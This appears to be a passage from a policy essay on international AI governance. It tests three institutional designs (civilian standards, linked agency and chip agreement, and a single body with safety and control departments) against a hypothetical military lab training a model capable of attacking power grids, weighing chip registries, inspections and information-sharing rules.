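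Safety standards might help bring about security control in two ways. Trager and colleagues expect civilian monitoring methods to be useful later for military AI. Scholefield and colleagues think people may act only after they see concrete harm, so better incident reporting could build support for a treaty. The IAEA shows that a modest institution can acquire stronger powers. It began work in 1957 and agreed on its model arrangement for NPT inspections only in the early 1970s, however, and governments may have less time with AI.

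### Testing three arrangements on one case

Suppose an army laboratory trains a model on 20,000 advanced chips in its own data centre. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days, the training takes about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above every compute threshold mentioned so far. The laboratory then tests the model and finds that it can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help, an ability that governments had agreed to treat as a danger threshold.

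Outsiders would need different information to check each threshold. If they knew the number and type of the laboratory's chips, they could estimate the most compute it might have used, but they would need access to the model to discover that it could attack a power grid.

The table compares three arrangements, assuming the army's state is a member of each. "Standards only" is a certification body for civilian AI. The "two linked bodies" are Belfield's agency and chip agreement. The "one body" has a safety department and a control department, with rules like those of the conditional treaty. Entries marked "inferred" apply the designers' rules to a situation those rules do not explicitly address.

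| | Standards only | Two linked bodies | One body with two departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the training? | The army's own government. Others would depend on spies, leaks or an accident (inferred). | The chip registry shows who received the chips. Inspectors learn of the training only if the safeguards cover military sites (inferred). | Public testers, during training. Foreign members learn if the testers or inspectors tell them (inferred). |
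| Who learns of the dangerous ability? | The army and perhaps its government (inferred). | Probably no outsider, unless inspectors can test the model (inferred). | Public testers with access to the model. |
| Who may act? | The army's own government (inferred). | Exporting states may withhold more chips. | Testers may find the risk unacceptable, and the army's government must then impose a pause. |
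| What fails first? | Other states get no warning (inferred). | The army keeps the chips and the model it already has (inferred). | The army's government refuses access or disputes the result (inferred). |

**Standards only.** The civilian regulator has no authority over the laboratory, so the state keeps its certificate. An exception might arise if the army rented a commercial data centre, because the operator would have to report large training runs. But the operator would report to the national regulator, which might not be free to share the information. The civilian rules would apply if a company later wanted to release the model, because release also requires a licence.

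Other countries would therefore have no warning, and no agreed procedure to follow if they found out by other means. They could still complain through diplomats or impose sanctions, as they can today. But the safety body could continue its work, and its experts could still meet to compare testing methods even if the governments were no longer speaking to one another.

**Two linked bodies.** The registry would give other states an early sign that something large was under way, since 20,000 chips are hard to buy unnoticed. But it would not show what the army was using them for, which might be weather forecasting or analysing satellite pictures. To find out, the agency would need remote monitoring or inspections, and the army's government would have to accept them. Belfield's account of the agency mainly concerns companies, so governments would have to negotiate its access to military sites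 separately.

Withholding chips would be a slow penalty. The army would still have its model, and its 20,000 chips would keep working unless they needed the electronic approval that Belfield describes. He argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, but better algorithms also make old chips more useful. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a laboratory with a constant budget could, after four years, train a model that would once have cost a hundred times as much.

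The penalty would also affect states unequally. According to Belfield, the most concentrated parts of the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the laboratory were American, the other four governments would have to stop supplying their most powerful ally, which designs many of the chips. If it were Chinese, the threat would be weak, because the United States and its allies already restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The penalty would work best against countries that import many chips and make none, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield thinks might resent it. All of this except the location of the industry is inference.

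A single body with two departments is the only one of the three arrangements whose rules would let a tester discover the dangerous ability before the army finished training the model. It would also require a government to stop its own armed forces from completing a weapon it might consider essential.

The testers might not be independent. Scholefield and colleagues describe research suggesting that AI institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own countries, because those tests require high-level security clearance. Institutes elsewhere would have to accept the results. The army's own government would then employ the people who tested its model. International inspectors could check the testers' work, but only if the treaty gave the inspectors access to a military laboratory.

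The government could also argue that the model had not really crossed the threshold. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Similarly, a model that shuts down a simulated power grid might fail against a real one. Foreign governments would probably not accept that argument without seeing the tests, which the army would want to keep secret.

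A dispute of this kind could spread to the safety department. The state might recall its experts, withhold incident reports or block the budget, and its opponents might try to suspend it from all the body's work. Separate budgets and voting rules would reduce this risk. So would Huang's system of protocols, if each state could choose which ones to join. But the more independent the two departments became, the more the arrangement would resemble two institutions.

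### Connecting two institutions

The most important question is whether inspectors can enter military laboratories, which does not depend on the number of institutions. If governments accepted inspections, two bodies could carry them out as well as one. If they refused, a single body would have a control department with little to inspect, and would expose its safety work to the resulting disputes. Since governments do not yet accept such inspections, it seems better to start with civilian standards and create a separate control body when enough states are ready.

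The designers of the civilian body could prepare for this by choosing definitions and methods of counting compute that inspectors might later apply to military models, so that governments would not have to negotiate them again. The body's staff could also develop the compute-reporting devices those inspections would need.

The two institutions would need a strict rule about what information passes between them. If the safety body had to send everything to the control body, states would report fewer accidents for fear of inspections or chip embargoes. If it sent nothing, it might have evidence of a hidden military programme and be unable to warn anyone. As a compromise, the safety body could pass on records of large chip purchases and unlicensed training runs, but not incident reports or voluntary test results. A state could then report a fault in its model without prompting an inspection,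 while a secret data centre would still attract inspectors' attention.
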